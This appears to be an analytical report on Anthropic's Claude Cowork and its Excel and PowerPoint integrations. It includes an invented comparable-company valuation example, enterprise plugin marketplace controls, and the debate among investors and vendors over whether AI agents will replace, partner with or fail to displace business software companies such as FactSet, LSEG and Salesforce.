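Updating a recruitment record differs from drafting a letter because other people may act on the record. Cowork gives the user control at several points. The user chooses what Claude can reach, approves significant actions, and answers Claude's questions before it builds a comps table. Claude then reports its progress without waiting for an instruction at each step, as Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026) describes. The user can check the finished work before sending it.

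But a person does not approve every step. Anthropic says in *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*, which covers a later update, that its logs record whether each action was approved manually or automatically. Administrators on the Enterprise plan can also change what Claude is allowed to do, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork*. A bank that wanted a senior banker to review every valuation could add that rule to the skill, but the rule would have the same weakness as the one about web searches. The bank would be safer keeping the check in its own procedures.

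### A valuation in Excel and PowerPoint

At the launch, Anthropic also previewed a link between Claude's add-ins for Excel and PowerPoint, which put Claude in a panel beside the spreadsheet or slides. Bankers often build a valuation in Excel and present it in PowerPoint, so the link suits comparable company analysis ("comps"), which Anthropic used as an example in March. The company and figures below are invented.

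Suppose an analyst is preparing a pitch to the owners of Larkfield, a private company that makes kitchen equipment. Larkfield earns $50 million a year before interest, tax and the falling value of its equipment, a measure known as EBITDA. It owes $60 million more than it has in cash. The analyst asks Claude in Cowork to value Larkfield against similar listed companies. Claude loads the comps skill and asks who the valuation is for. It then collects figures on five companies through the FactSet connector and builds this table in an Excel workbook:

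| Company | Value including debt | EBITDA | Value divided by EBITDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,200 million | $100 million | 12 |
| B | $2,600 million | $200 million | 13 |
| C | $700 million | $50 million | 14 |
| D | $900 million | $60 million | 15 |
| E | $1,500 million | $50 million | 30 |

The median (middle) figure in the last column is 14. Claude multiplies Larkfield's $50 million by 14 and gets $700 million for the whole business. It then subtracts the $60 million of net debt, which leaves $640 million for the owners.

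The analyst still has to decide whether that is sensible. Company E is far more expensive than the others, perhaps because investors expect it to grow quickly. If Claude had used the average of 16.8 instead of the median, the owners' share would have come to $780 million, which is $140 million more. According to Anthropic's *Six skills for financial service professionals*, the skill's results should include written reasons for the companies chosen, so the analyst can look there for why Company E is on the list.

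The analyst now opens the workbook in Excel and the bank's pitch in PowerPoint, with Claude's add-in running in each, and asks for a slide that summarises the valuation. Claude reads the workbook and writes a slide with a chart of the five companies and the $640 million result. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in PowerPoint*, it can use the bank's slide template and make the chart an ordinary PowerPoint chart that people can edit by hand.

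Claude carries over both the figures, which the analyst could have copied by hand, and what it has learned while working on the spreadsheet, such as how the model fits together and which cells hold the main results. Anthropic's *Work across Excel and PowerPoint* describes the latter as carrying the "context" forward. In the Larkfield example, Claude should already know that $700 million is the value of the business and $640 million is what the owners would receive. Pasting the wrong figure into a slide would misstate the amount by $60 million.

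The slide probably does not change by itself when the spreadsheet does. Anthropic says users can ask Claude to update a PowerPoint chart with the latest Excel figures. If the analyst drops Company E, the median falls to 13.5 and the owners' value to $615 million, but the slide may still show $640 million until someone asks for an update.

Anthropic offered the link as an early research preview to paying users on Mac and Windows, when the PowerPoint add-in was also still a preview. The link moved to beta on 11 March, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic gives Claude shared context across Microsoft Excel and PowerPoint*. Anthropic also added skills to the add-ins that day, according to its *Advancing Claude for Excel and PowerPoint* (2026). An analyst could then run a saved valuation procedure from inside Excel.

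Even in March, Claude could not create or open files from the add-in, so it could work only on files that were already open. It also did not save conversations between sessions. The link was on by default for individual subscribers and off by default for Team and Enterprise customers.

Anthropic also left add-in activity out of its Enterprise audit logs, which companies use to reconstruct who did what. A bank using the Excel and PowerPoint link in March therefore could not get an audit trail of that work from the logs, although Constellation Research had called the audit trail in Anthropic's tools a big advantage for regulated industries. By late 2026, the link also covered Word and Outlook, according to Anthropic's *Work across apps*. Enterprise customers could by then retrieve records of add-in sessions through a separate compliance service, but the audit logs still left out add-in activity.

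### Private marketplaces and controls

The most important part of the update for large customers may have been the private plugin marketplace, a catalogue of plugins that an administrator could now set up for the company's own staff. The administrator could build a plugin from one of Anthropic's templates or from scratch, and Claude would ask questions to tailor it to the company.

Axios' *Anthropic launches job-specific tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected experienced "power users" to design plugins for less experienced colleagues. At the bank in the Larkfield example, a senior analyst could write down that comps should use the median, leave out very small companies and follow the house style for slides. A new employee could then ask for a valuation without knowing these rules and get one that followed them, including any mistakes they contained.

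Companies that keep their plugins as code could also link a marketplace to a private GitHub repository, although Anthropic was still testing this with a limited group in February. This helps when several people maintain a plugin, because GitHub keeps a history of changes. In the later release of this feature, employees keep the last working version of a plugin if an update fails, according to Anthropic's *Manage plugins for your organization*.

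Administrators could track usage, costs and the tools Claude had used across teams. Cowork sent these records in OpenTelemetry, an open standard that many companies use to monitor software. By December 2026 Anthropic also showed how many people had used each plugin in the past 30 days and how many times they had run it. These counts help a company find plugins nobody wants, but they are a poor measure of usefulness, because an analyst who has to run a valuation three times to get it right adds three runs to the count.

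In February an administrator could install a plugin automatically or choose which individual employees received it. Anthropic has since set out four options:

- A required plugin is always on, and employees cannot remove it.
- A plugin installed by default is already there, but employees can turn it off.
- An available plugin appears in the catalogue for employees to add themselves.
- A plugin marked "not available" is hidden.

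Enterprise customers can choose a different option for each group of employees. A company might install the engineering plugin for its programmers, make it optional for the legal department, and hide it from everyone else. If an employee belongs to two groups with different settings, the setting that gives more access applies. For example, if a bank hides its deal plugin from the research department but installs it for a project team, a researcher who joins the team will get the plugin. Anthropic warns that groups are not meant to be "a security boundary". It advises companies that want to keep a plugin from most staff to hide it from the whole company first, then give access only to the groups that need it.

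Administrators can also limit which outside marketplaces employees add. This matters because a plugin can contain code as well as instructions, and The Decoder noted at the launch that Cowork's plugins had known security flaws. The limits apply only to marketplaces added later, so existing unwanted ones stay until someone removes them. The limits also do not cover plugins that employees upload as files, which administrators must block with a separate setting.

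## The view that AI agents will replace business software

Many of the investors who sold software shares in February expected agents like Claude Cowork to take over work that people now do in business software, and companies to stop paying for much of that software as a result. They worried most about software as a service (SaaS), which customers subscribe to and use over the internet. According to Fintool, Jeffrey Favuzza, who works on the trading desk at the investment bank Jefferies, said his colleagues called the selloff the "SaaSpocalypse".

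Some industry insiders share this view. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, and its technology chief, Shyam Sankar, argued for it on the company's earnings call, according to Fortune. GMT8 Press reports that Orlando Bravo, whose private equity firm Thoma Bravo specialises in software, expected AI to disrupt many listed software companies and thought the fall in some valuations was reasonable. Neither company is neutral, because Palantir sells its own AI software and Thoma Bravo can buy companies more cheaply when their shares fall, although Thoma Bravo also loses if the software companies it already owns become less valuable. The Swiss bank UBS estimated that at least half of software companies could face a substantial risk of disruption within five years.

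### How agents could take software companies' customers

Sales staff use a customer database such as Salesforce to look up clients, record calls and update the expected value of each deal, and their company pays for a seat for each of them. An agent with access to the database could read the notes from a call and update the record. Sales staff could ask the agent for whatever they needed, and many would rarely open Salesforce. The company would still need the database, but it could pay for fewer seats.

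The other half of the investors' reasoning, according to *Wall Street is convinced AI will kill SaaS* (Kahn, 2026), is that companies could write their own software. A company would ask a coding agent for a program that fits its needs, then cancel its subscription to a vendor's product.

The argument's last step is that the company supplying the AI model becomes a competitor, as Anthropic did to legal start-ups when it released its legal plugin. Bob Ambrogi, a legal technology writer quoted by Goodman, points out that many of these start-ups had assumed the model's developer would stay neutral. Anthropic also has a cost advantage because it pays only the cost of running Claude, while a start-up using Claude pays Anthropic's price. The start-up can switch to another developer's model, but that developer may also plan to compete with it.

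### Amodei's warning to software companies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the best-known warning on 5 May 2026 at a New York event where the company released ten agents for banks and insurers. Lichtenberg (2026) saw the release as part of Anthropic's attempt to become the "operating layer" for Wall Street, the system through which other financial tools run.

Amodei said that AI was making software cheaper to develop and that the industry as a whole would grow, but he said he did not know what would happen to today's SaaS companies. Those that dealt with AI directly could do better than ever, while others might "lose market value, go bankrupt, completely go bust", according to Reuters' *Anthropic deepens finance push as CEO Amodei warns of software disruption* (2026). Business Chief's *Anthropic CEO* quotes the remark more fully, including his comment that "it depends on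 the response".

That condition makes the warning hard to disprove, because anyone can say that a software company that failed did not adapt. Amodei was more specific about why the companies were vulnerable. According to Oninvest, he said they could no longer count on their software being too complex for others to write. This is plausible, since programming is what Claude does best, but it matters most for companies that were protected mainly by the difficulty of writing their code.

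### A customer with 1,000 seats

Even a modest cut in seats can sharply reduce a software company's profit. Suppose a vendor charges $100 a month for each seat and spends $10 a month serving it. A customer with 1,000 seats cuts them by 20% because agents now do some of the work. The customer's share of the vendor's other costs, such as programmers' salaries, stays at $840,000 a year. The vendor's annual profit from that customer falls from $240,000 to $24,000.

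| Per year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | 1,000 | 800 |
| Revenue | $1,200,000 | $960,000 |
| Cost of serving the seats | $120,000 | $96,000 |
| Other costs | $840,000 | $840,000 |
| Profit | $240,000 | $24,000 |

Revenue falls by 20% and profit by 90%, even though the customer keeps the software. If many customers made the same cut, the vendor could reduce its other costs too, perhaps by using AI to write its own software, but that would take time.

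The vendor could instead raise its price to $122.50 a seat, which would bring its profit back to $240,000. The customer would then pay $1,176,000 a year, only 2% less than before, and would have a good reason to look for another supplier.

Dubach (2026), in *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox*, describes a more hopeful possibility, in which software companies charge for completed work. The vendor in the example could make up its lost profit by charging $216,000 a year for tasks done by its own agents, if the agents cost nothing to run. If half of each fee went to Anthropic or another model developer, the vendor would need to charge $432,000 a year.

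### What an agent can and cannot copy

Agents can most easily copy the parts of a product that help people do routine work, such as forms, standard reports and the steps for getting an invoice approved. Licensed data is much harder to replace. Claude can build a table of comparable companies without FactSet's screens, but it needs reliable figures, and Anthropic instructs it to look first to suppliers such as FactSet and S&P. Legal publishers have a similar advantage. ComplexDiscovery's *Market Reaction or Overreaction?* notes that Thomson Reuters, LexisNexis and Wolters Kluwer own decades of organised case law and contract data.

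Companies also need records that an auditor can trust, so an accounting system has to show who made each entry and when. A company that replaced its system would have to move years of records without losing any. One of the agents Anthropic released in May reconciles a company's general ledger, according to Wealth Professional's *Anthropic's new finance agents could put some software firms out of business*. The agent works on top of an accounting system, which the company still has to own or rent.

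Legal responsibility protects software companies less than it might seem. ComplexDiscovery calls the time lawyers spend checking AI's work a "Verification Tax". If Claude reviews a contract in five minutes but a lawyer needs an hour to check the result, a job that used to take two hours still takes more than one. But lawyers also have to check drafts from an established legal publisher's AI tool. The need for checking helps the publisher only if its drafts are easier to check than Claude's, for example because they link to the relevant cases.

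In *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, Klotz (2026) divides business software similarly. He expects companies to build more of their own simple tools and custom programs that set them apart from competitors, but to keep buying regulated products and the systems that hold their essential records. Analysts at the research firm Gartner reached a similar conclusion about Cowork in February. They wrote in a note quoted by Nolan that its plugins could disrupt individual office tasks but were "not a replacement for SaaS applications managing critical business operations".

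Klotz's main economic argument is that most of a program's cost comes after it is written. A common estimate is that running, repairing and improving a program account for 60% to 80% of its cost. If a program costs $1 million over its lifetime and $700,000 of that comes after the first version, getting the first version written for free saves only $300,000. But the estimate comes from work published between 1980 and 2002, when people did all the maintenance. Klotz himself lists agents that find and repair faults in running programs as an emerging ability. If these agents become reliable, those later costs will fall too.

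Replacing an essential system is also risky. James Cortada, a historian of information technology, told Kahn that using AI to write a new payroll system is like changing a tyre on a moving car. He expects most customers to use the AI features that their existing suppliers add. But the economist Oliver Hart told Kahn that some companies might experiment with their own software mainly to get better terms from suppliers. AI could therefore reduce a software company's income by pushing it to lower its prices, even if it keeps all its customers.

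Owning the data does not guarantee the old profits either. A bank might keep paying for FactSet's figures but stop paying for the software its analysts use to read them. Michael Kennedy, who works on legal technology at the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, told Goodman that the selloff in legal publishers was probably "more a bet against future growth than against survival". Predicting slower growth is a more defensible version of the replacement view than predicting that Thomson Reuters will disappear.

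### What a fall in share prices can show

A share's price depends on what investors expect the company to earn in all future years, so it can fall a long way before the company loses any sales. Suppose investors expect a company to earn $100 million next year and its profit to grow by 5% a year indefinitely, and they want a return of 10% a year. A standard formula divides next year's profit by the required return minus the growth rate, which makes the company worth $2 billion. If investors lower their growth forecast to 4%, the divisor rises from 5% to 6% and the value drops to $1.67 billion. That is a fall of 17%, slightly more than Thomson Reuters lost on 3 February, even though investors still expect the company to earn $100 million next year.

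Analysts' forecasts fit this explanation. Advisor Perspectives reported in February that analysts expected earnings at large American software and services companies to rise 19% in 2026, up from the 16% they expected a few months earlier. But their estimates of longer-term growth had started to fall, according to Marquette Associates' *A Bug in the Software*.

Investors also changed their minds quickly. Goodman reports that Thomson Reuters shares rose 11% on 24 February, after the company's chief executive appeared at Anthropic's launch. The company is very unlikely to have lost and regained enough customers in three weeks to explain the swing in its share price.

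Some of the selling may have been mechanical rather than a judgment about individual companies. The asset manager DPAM estimates that index funds, hedge funds and retail investors account for about two-thirds of trading, and argues that they often cut their holdings automatically when prices fall. Software shares had also been falling since October 2025 and had lost almost 30% by February 2026, according to the Bank for International Settlements paper *Private credit's software lending meets AI disruption* (2026).

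Researchers try to separate these causes with event studies, which estimate how a share would normally have moved given the rest of the market and treat the difference from its actual movement as the effect of the news. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, studied eight companies that maintain or modernise older computer systems, including IBM and Accenture. Their shares did 6.39% worse than expected over the three trading days around the 24 February launch.

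That figure is weak evidence for or against the view that agents will replace business software. Gong measured the eight companies against seven others that included Salesforce, ServiceNow and Adobe, so a fall that hit all fifteen equally would not appear in the result. Most of the shortfall also came before the launch, on 23 February, when IBM's shares fell after Anthropic's post about COBOL. When Gong started counting on 24 February, the shortfall was only 0.92%.

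A broader study by the research firm Prometeia covered 13 AI events between May 2025 and February 2026. FinTech Global's *Generative AI shifts from market boom to disruption risk* reports that software and IT shares did 0.75% worse than expected in the ten days after these events. After events between 2022 and 2025, they had done 0.37% better than expected. This is reasonable evidence that investors had begun to treat AI news as bad for software companies. But because the study averages over many announcements, it does not show how much of the fall on 3 February came from Anthropic's plugins.

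The results of any such study depend on which days it counts. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), a Chinese AI model released on 20 January 2025 moved prices mainly between 24 and 27 January. Anthropic's plugins also came out two trading days before the heaviest selling. Counting only the release day can miss a delayed reaction, but counting two weeks will include company results and other unrelated news.

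Loans are a better test of whether investors expect software companies to go bankrupt, because a company that has stopped growing can still repay its lenders. BIS found in March that shares in listed lending funds with many software loans had done about 5 percentage points worse since October than shares in funds with few. By July, however, BIS's *AI disruption in private credit* (2026) found that uncertainty about AI had not yet affected the loans themselves.

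### What the view predicts

If agents are replacing business software, customers are likely to renew their contracts for fewer seats, with the largest cuts where agents do the most work. The cuts may take a while to appear, since customers on yearly contracts usually can't reduce their seats until renewal. Companies that mainly sell interfaces and routine workflows are likely to suffer before those that own data or keep essential records.

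Renewals should also bring in less money. Software companies measure this with net revenue retention, which is what existing customers spend now as a percentage of what they spent a year earlier. The customer in the example would have a figure of 80%. A weak figure is not enough to blame AI, though. The consulting firm Bain found that retention had already stalled, partly because fewer employees who needed the software were still without it.

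Prices should also fall, but they could do so without agents replacing the software. UBS expects many new programs to push down prices and profit margins even if large companies are slow to switch. Kahn describes a similar change in printing. Desktop publishing made commercial print shops easier to start, and their number in the United States reached a record 62,000 in 1995, although the technology had been expected to put them out of business. Typesetters lost their jobs, and the extra competition cut the shops' profits. If software changes the same way, customers will pay less per seat but keep buying it, so falling prices would support the replacement view only if seat counts fell too.

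## The view that Claude will work through existing software and data companies

Anthropic said in February that it did not intend to replace the companies whose shares had fallen. RTÉ reports that Scott White, Anthropic's head of product for enterprise, told Reuters on the day of the launch that Claude Cowork was not "trying to own every workflow". White said Anthropic would provide "infrastructure and intelligence", and its partners and customers would bring their business knowledge, expertise and relationships.

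Anthropic had good reason to reassure its partners, because Claude needs their data and a company that expects Claude to replace it has little reason to share any. Durán reports in *Anthropic launches AI tools for investment banking, HR and design* that White also called it "a little bit of an overreach or overreaction" to connect share prices to a single product release. He was right that the slump had started before the plugins, but he did not address investors' worry about where a whole series of releases was leading.

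His statement still allows Anthropic to own many workflows, just not all of them. If Cowork becomes the "front door for work" that White described, office workers will go through Anthropic first, whoever owns the programs behind it.

### What each side supplies

Kate Jensen described the partners at the launch as "domain experts with the data and trusted relationships" that Claude needs, VentureBeat reports. Claude can work out how a rise in interest rates affects a company's value, but it has no access to this morning's bond prices unless someone supplies them. Data companies also license each dataset to particular customers, so someone has to check that a bank has paid for the figures it requests.

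Trust matters most when a customer's documents are confidential. Steve Hasker of Thomson Reuters said his company gave users of CoCounsel, its AI assistant, an "ironclad guarantee" that their material would not appear in its AI's output. A law firm may accept that promise more readily from a publisher it has used for decades than from Anthropic, which was founded in 2021.

Some partners put Claude inside their own products. Salesforce does this in Slack, so customers still open Slack and pay Salesforce, which buys the model from Anthropic. FactSet and LSEG have gone further and made their data available inside Claude, so customers can open Anthropic's product instead of theirs.

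LSEG (2025) announced its arrangement with Anthropic in October 2025, three months before the first plugins. Ron Lefferts, who helps run LSEG's data business, spoke of "meeting our customers wherever their workflows are taking place". If a bank's analysts are moving to Claude anyway, LSEG would rather supply them there than lose them. The companies also agreed to share sales leads. Claude customers who want more data can license Workspace, LSEG's main program for finance professionals, and Workspace customers can license Claude. LSEG made this choice well before the selloff, so it was not simply trying to calm its shareholders.

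### Who earns what from an analyst's question

Prince's *Supercharge Claude's financial skills with LSEG data* explains which LSEG data Claude uses for several common finance jobs. One of these jobs is writing the memo that a private equity firm's staff use to persuade its investment committee to approve a deal.

Suppose a firm wants to buy Larkfield, the invented kitchen equipment maker, for $700 million, $300 million of it borrowed. An analyst asks Claude to draft the memo. Claude loads the relevant skill and, for the part about borrowing, requests current government interest rates and details of similar companies' bonds from LSEG's server. The server checks that the firm has licensed this data and sends it.

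If the government rate is 4% and similar companies pay 3 percentage points more, the loan will cost about 7%, or $21 million a year. Larkfield earns $50 million before interest, so it can pay. An analyst who used last quarter's government rate of 3.5% would have put the cost at $19.5 million.

If the loan has a variable rate, Claude can also use LSEG's pricing tool to calculate the cost of fixing the payments with an interest rate swap. LSEG's *Trusted Financial Data for AI* argues that such calculations need exact methods, because a language model may only approximate the answer. LSEG therefore sells calculations as well as data, although the usual summary is that the partner brings data and Claude brings reasoning. Customers may still need those calculations even if they stop using LSEG's screens.

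The private equity firm pays Anthropic for Claude, either by subscription or by usage. It pays LSEG separately for the data, under a subscription it must already have, and it needs credentials to connect the two. Neither Prince nor LSEG's 2025 announcement mentions a commission between the companies. On these terms, LSEG loses no revenue if the analyst never opens Workspace, as long as the firm renews its subscription. Unless the contract charges for usage, LSEG also earns the same amount even if Claude retrieves fifty times as much data.

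The firm should also check which data the connector covers. Prince describes skills that use historical share prices, but LSEG's product page lists those prices among the data it plans to add.

FactSet is changing its contracts so that it earns more when agents use more data. Its finance chief, Josh Warren, explained the approach on a 1 July earnings call, transcribed in Statementdog's *FactSet Research Systems Inc. (FDS) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Most of FactSet's recurring revenue still comes from fixed subscriptions and licences. Its newer agreements cover a customer's whole company, set a minimum payment and allow charges to rise with use.

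The table uses invented prices to show why the minimum matters. In the example, a bank pays $20,000 a year for each FactSet workstation, the program its analysts use to look up and study data, then cuts its workstations from 50 to 40.

| What the bank does | Pays per workstation | Pays under an agreement with a $1 million minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps 50 workstations | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
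| Cuts to 40, and its agents request little data | $800,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Cuts to 40, and its agents request a lot of data | $800,000 | $1,150,000 |

The average FactSet contract renewed in Q3 2026 was about 30% longer than before, with prices broadly unchanged, according to AllMind's *Q3 2026 FactSet Research Systems Inc Earnings Call* (2026). A bank that expected to need less data would be foolish to commit for longer.

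### Partners' shares on 24 February and 5 May

Investors seemed to accept the partnership argument at first. Thomson Reuters shares rose more than 11% on the day of the February launch. Durán reports gains of nearly 6% for Docusign, 5% for FactSet and 4% for Salesforce. Barchart's *Why FactSet (FDS) Stock Is Up Today* reports that FactSet was up 7% at one point that afternoon and attributes the rise to the idea that the company's data could become more valuable inside AI tools.

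Some of this buying was probably hasty. Spotify, an Anthropic customer with no data to sell through Claude, jumped 3% after its name appeared on screen and then lost the gain.

The partners' shares also recovered only part of their earlier losses. The falls of 3 and 5 February reduced a $100 holding in FactSet to about $81, and a 5% rise brought it back to about $85. Software shares as a whole had lost a quarter of their value between Cowork's release and 23 February, according to *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI*, and did not recover that loss that week.

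On 5 May Anthropic released its ten finance agents, and FactSet's shares fell by as much as 8.1% during the day. Morningstar lost more than 3%, and investors also sold shares in S&P Global and Moody's, according to ThePrint's *Anthropic targets Wall Street with new AI finance agents* (2026). Moody's fell even though the same release brought its data into Claude.

After the February launch, VentureBeat suggested that investors had begun to distinguish Anthropic's partners, which might benefit, from other companies. The falls in May count against that reading, because FactSet and S&P Global had been partners all along. Dario Amodei's warning to software companies came on the same day and may have caused part of the selling. But the agents were also designed to draft pitches and review accounts, work that people do with FactSet's own software. Investors apparently had not decided whether Claude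 was a new way for FactSet to sell its data or a competitor, and FactSet's share price moved with whichever idea was in the news.

### Who keeps the customer

A partner whose customers do their work in Claude may lose its direct hold on them. Analysts spend years learning a workstation's commands and building spreadsheets around them, which makes their employer reluctant to change supplier. *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI* notes that agents could end this "lock-in", because an agent can operate a program it has never used before. Anthropic's skill for comparing companies already accepts figures from several suppliers. If analysts work only in Claude, their bank could switch suppliers without retraining anyone, and could use the threat of leaving to get a lower price.

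The partner would also know less about its customers. In the Larkfield example, LSEG receives a request for interest rates, while Claude has the whole memo. And Anthropic may sell a competing product, as legal software companies discovered in January. VentureBeat writes that Anthropic seems to see "no bright line" between helping partners and competing with them.

FactSet's chief executive, Sanoke Viswanathan, concedes part of this. He said on the July call that the workstation's user interface was "less relevant" and that FactSet was rebuilding it for agents. Nearly 250,000 people use the workstations. In the spring, an analyst at Autonomous Research asked him how FactSet would balance them against direct sales of data, and he favoured selling through several channels, according to Barchart's *FactSet's Q1 Earnings Call*. That is sensible, but it is still unclear how much a bank will pay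 for a workstation if its staff rarely open it.

But the data may gain users even if the workstation loses them. Viswanathan said in July that about 20% of the people using FactSet's connector were new to FactSet. More than a fifth of its 100 largest clients were paying for the connector, and about 90% of the deals that included it had increased the value of the client's contract. One of the ten largest banks had doubled its data subscriptions because of AI. He also said that clients who used data through the connector tended to buy more of FactSet's other products, including workstations.

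These figures are encouraging, but clients who already wanted more data are the most likely to add a connector, so the connector may not have caused all of the increase. The sums are also still small. FactSet's annual subscriptions grew by $35 million that quarter, on a total of $2.48 billion, and a little over 10% of that growth, or roughly $4 million, came directly from AI products. Requests for data through the connector's underlying service were 13 times higher than in the previous quarter, so use was growing far faster than income.

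Partners also do not depend on Anthropic alone. By July, LSEG's customers could reach its data through ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini as well as Claude, and FactSet had similar arrangements. If Anthropic demanded a share of LSEG's fees, LSEG could send its customers to one of Anthropic's competitors. But the open standard that lets LSEG connect to several AI products also makes it easier for a bank to replace LSEG.

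The side that is harder to replace will be stronger. Several companies sell capable AI models, but very few own decades of detailed bond prices, which favours LSEG. FactSet's position is more mixed. Its connector launched with nine datasets, including company accounts and share prices, which a bank can get from many suppliers, but also a map of companies' supply chains, which would take a competitor much longer to build.

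The argument is even weaker for Salesforce, because most of the records in its database belong to its customers, who can take them elsewhere. To keep them, Salesforce has to rely on the difficulty of moving the records and on the rules and permissions that customers have built around them.

The data companies LSEG and FactSet also want to remain places where analysts work, though both seem happy to have Claude as a sales channel. LSEG sells its own agents inside Workspace and Microsoft's office programs. FactSet wants banks to run agents on its platform, including agents made by other companies.

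### What the view predicts

If this view is right, customers will keep paying roughly today's prices for licensed data while agents make a growing share of the requests. More revenue should come from company-wide agreements and usage fees, and less from individual seats. FactSet (2026) reported subscription growth of 7.0% in September, which fits this view so far.

Seats would fall under both the partnership view and the replacement view, so a fall would not disprove the partnership view. The total amount each customer pays is a better test. When the bank in the example gives up ten workstations, FactSet's income from the bank falls to $800,000 if the replacement view is right and stays at $1 million or more if the partnership view is right.

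Frequent changes of supplier or steep discounts for customers who threaten to leave would count against the partnership view. The clearest evidence against it would be Anthropic buying data in bulk and including it in the price of Claude. A bank could then cancel its LSEG or FactSet subscription and still get the data, leaving the data company with one very large customer in place of many smaller ones.

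## The view that Anthropic's advantage will not last

Agents could take over a lot of office work without Anthropic earning much from it. Some sceptics think Anthropic's workplace products are easy to copy and that its customers can use another company's model for the same work. They could be right whether or not Salesforce and FactSet lose business.

### How much of a plugin other companies can copy

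The bank in the Larkfield example could move its comps plugin from Claude to another model. The skill is a text file, and any capable model can follow its instruction to use the median and leave out very small companies. The FactSet connector uses an open standard, so the bank could keep that too, as long as it keeps paying FactSet. Another developer has already adapted Anthropic's comps command for OpenClaw, an open-source agent.

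The bank could copy the text in minutes, but it would still have to rebuild the parts that belong to Cowork, such as the settings that control which employees get the plugin. Another model might also classify different companies as very small, so the bank would have to test the result, which could take days.

The app around the plugins may not be much harder to reproduce. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI adoption at the Wharton business school, noted in a post quoted by GeekWire that Anthropic built Cowork in a couple of weeks using Claude Code. He was asking whether Microsoft could keep up with that pace, but any competitor with a good coding agent can work quickly too.

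### Competing products from Microsoft, OpenAI and Google

Microsoft announced Copilot Cowork, which it built with Anthropic, on 9 March. Its shares had fallen more than 14% since Claude Cowork came out. *Microsoft unveils Copilot Cowork agents built on Anthropic’s AI* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the product used Claude as its model and the same "harness" as Claude Cowork, meaning the software that lets a model use tools and limits what it can do. A user could ask it to prepare for a customer meeting, and it would assemble the slides, collect the financial figures, email the team and book preparation time.

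The main difference was that Claude Cowork ran on the user's computer, while Copilot Cowork ran in the customer's protected area of Microsoft's cloud, where it could use the user's email, meetings and documents. Jared Spataro, who runs marketing for Microsoft's workplace AI, called running in the cloud "a feature, not a bug". It suits a company that doesn't want agents working on hundreds of laptops, but is less useful to someone who keeps their files on their laptop.

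Microsoft opened Copilot Cowork to all business customers on 16 June (Moore, 2026, *Microsoft makes Copilot Cowork open to everyone*). By November, users could choose between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models or use the Auto setting, which picks a model for each task and can split a large job among several. Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (2026) also describes the company's own plugins, including one with 19 skills for sales staff. Microsoft says that nearly 80% of the Fortune 500 use Copilot Cowork, but the figure does not show how widely each company uses it.

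OpenAI aims its offer more at companies that want to build their own tools. Hayden's *Frontier Model Developers Ride High, But SaaS Vendors Remain Critical* describes OpenAI Frontier as a platform for developing AI applications and groups OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with Claude Code. A company could use Frontier to build something much like a Cowork plugin, but Cowork gives an accountant a finished app and a working plugin.

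Google launched Gemini Enterprise in October 2025 to let employees search their company's data and build agents without writing code. It first worked with data in online services such as Google Workspace and Microsoft 365, whereas Cowork first worked with a folder on the user's computer. Google also sells Claude through its cloud business, so it earns some money from customers who prefer Anthropic's model.

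Microsoft can also earn money from Claude's users. Its Agent 365 service, which costs $15 per user a month, lets a company monitor all its agents, including those made with other suppliers' software. Microsoft also sells Agent 365, Copilot and its office programs together for $99, compared with $117 if bought separately. A company that already pays for this package has less reason to buy Claude Cowork too.

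### Microsoft as investor, customer and competitor

Besides investing in Anthropic and selling it computing, Microsoft buys Claude for Copilot and competes with Claude for office workers.

Microsoft became a customer because Copilot was struggling. In the summer of 2025 users complained that it was buggy and poor at automating work in Excel and PowerPoint, according to Holmes, in *How Microsoft’s New Office Chief Fixed Copilot and Won Over Nadella*. Parekh (2026), summarising that report in *AI*, writes that Charles Lamanna, then one of Microsoft's presidents, proposed paying for Anthropic's models. The company's commercial chief objected to the price, since Microsoft could use OpenAI's models at no extra cost. Lamanna won the argument with demonstrations in which Claude did better calculations in Excel and made better-looking slides.

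OpenAI's models caught up with Anthropic's during 2026, and Lamanna had Copilot use them more for its agent features. His teams also built a router, a program that sends each task to the cheapest model that can do it well enough. Lamanna had warned against "model monogamy", by which he meant building Copilot around one model's behavior.

This is strong evidence for the sceptics, because Microsoft paid for Claude while it was better and moved work away once the difference narrowed. But Parekh reports that Microsoft was still on track to pay Anthropic more than $2 billion a year, about 3% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter sales. Most companies also have less to gain from switching than Microsoft, because they have to pay for OpenAI's models.

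Holmes reports in *Microsoft Data Shows Claude Is Stalling Against Copilot in Office* that Microsoft's internal data in November showed use of Claude inside Office apps stalling relative to Copilot. Microsoft has an interest in that conclusion, and the figures cover only work done inside its programs. They could miss an analyst who asks Cowork to build a spreadsheet from a folder of files and never opens Claude in Excel.

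### The "peak Anthropic" argument

Constellation Research's *Anthropic vs. SaaS*, published at the start of March, argued that "we're nearing peak Anthropic hype if we're not there already". Its author, Larry Dignan, was mocking the way investors sold a new group of shares after each Anthropic announcement. The firm repeated the argument in a video, *Are We at Peak Anthropic?* (2026). But Dignan expected Anthropic to become a platform that sits across other companies' systems and does the reasoning, and he did not predict that it would lose its lead.

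Dignan called Anthropic an "ingredient brand" because Salesforce, ServiceNow and many other software companies put Claude inside their own products. He thought this made Anthropic less likely to destroy them. It also supports the sceptics' case by making Anthropic easier to replace, since a software company can switch models without retraining its customers. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, told investors that the company's Agentforce product already used several companies' models.

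Dignan also wrote that much of Anthropic's revenue came from seats and subscriptions, like a software company's. But most of it comes from customers who pay by usage, who can spend less without cancelling.

### What the contracts allow

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported in October that Anthropic has promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, much of it regardless of demand. Many of its customers, however, can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice.

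Anthropic has been trying to change this by offering discounts to businesses that commit to spending a minimum amount for several years and cannot cancel. Suppose a company agrees to spend at least $10 million a year for three years and gets 20% off the standard price. The table shows what it pays in one year.

| Claude use at standard prices | No commitment | $10 million minimum, 20% off |
|---|---|---|
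| $15 million | $15 million | $12 million |
| $12.5 million | $12.5 million | $10 million |
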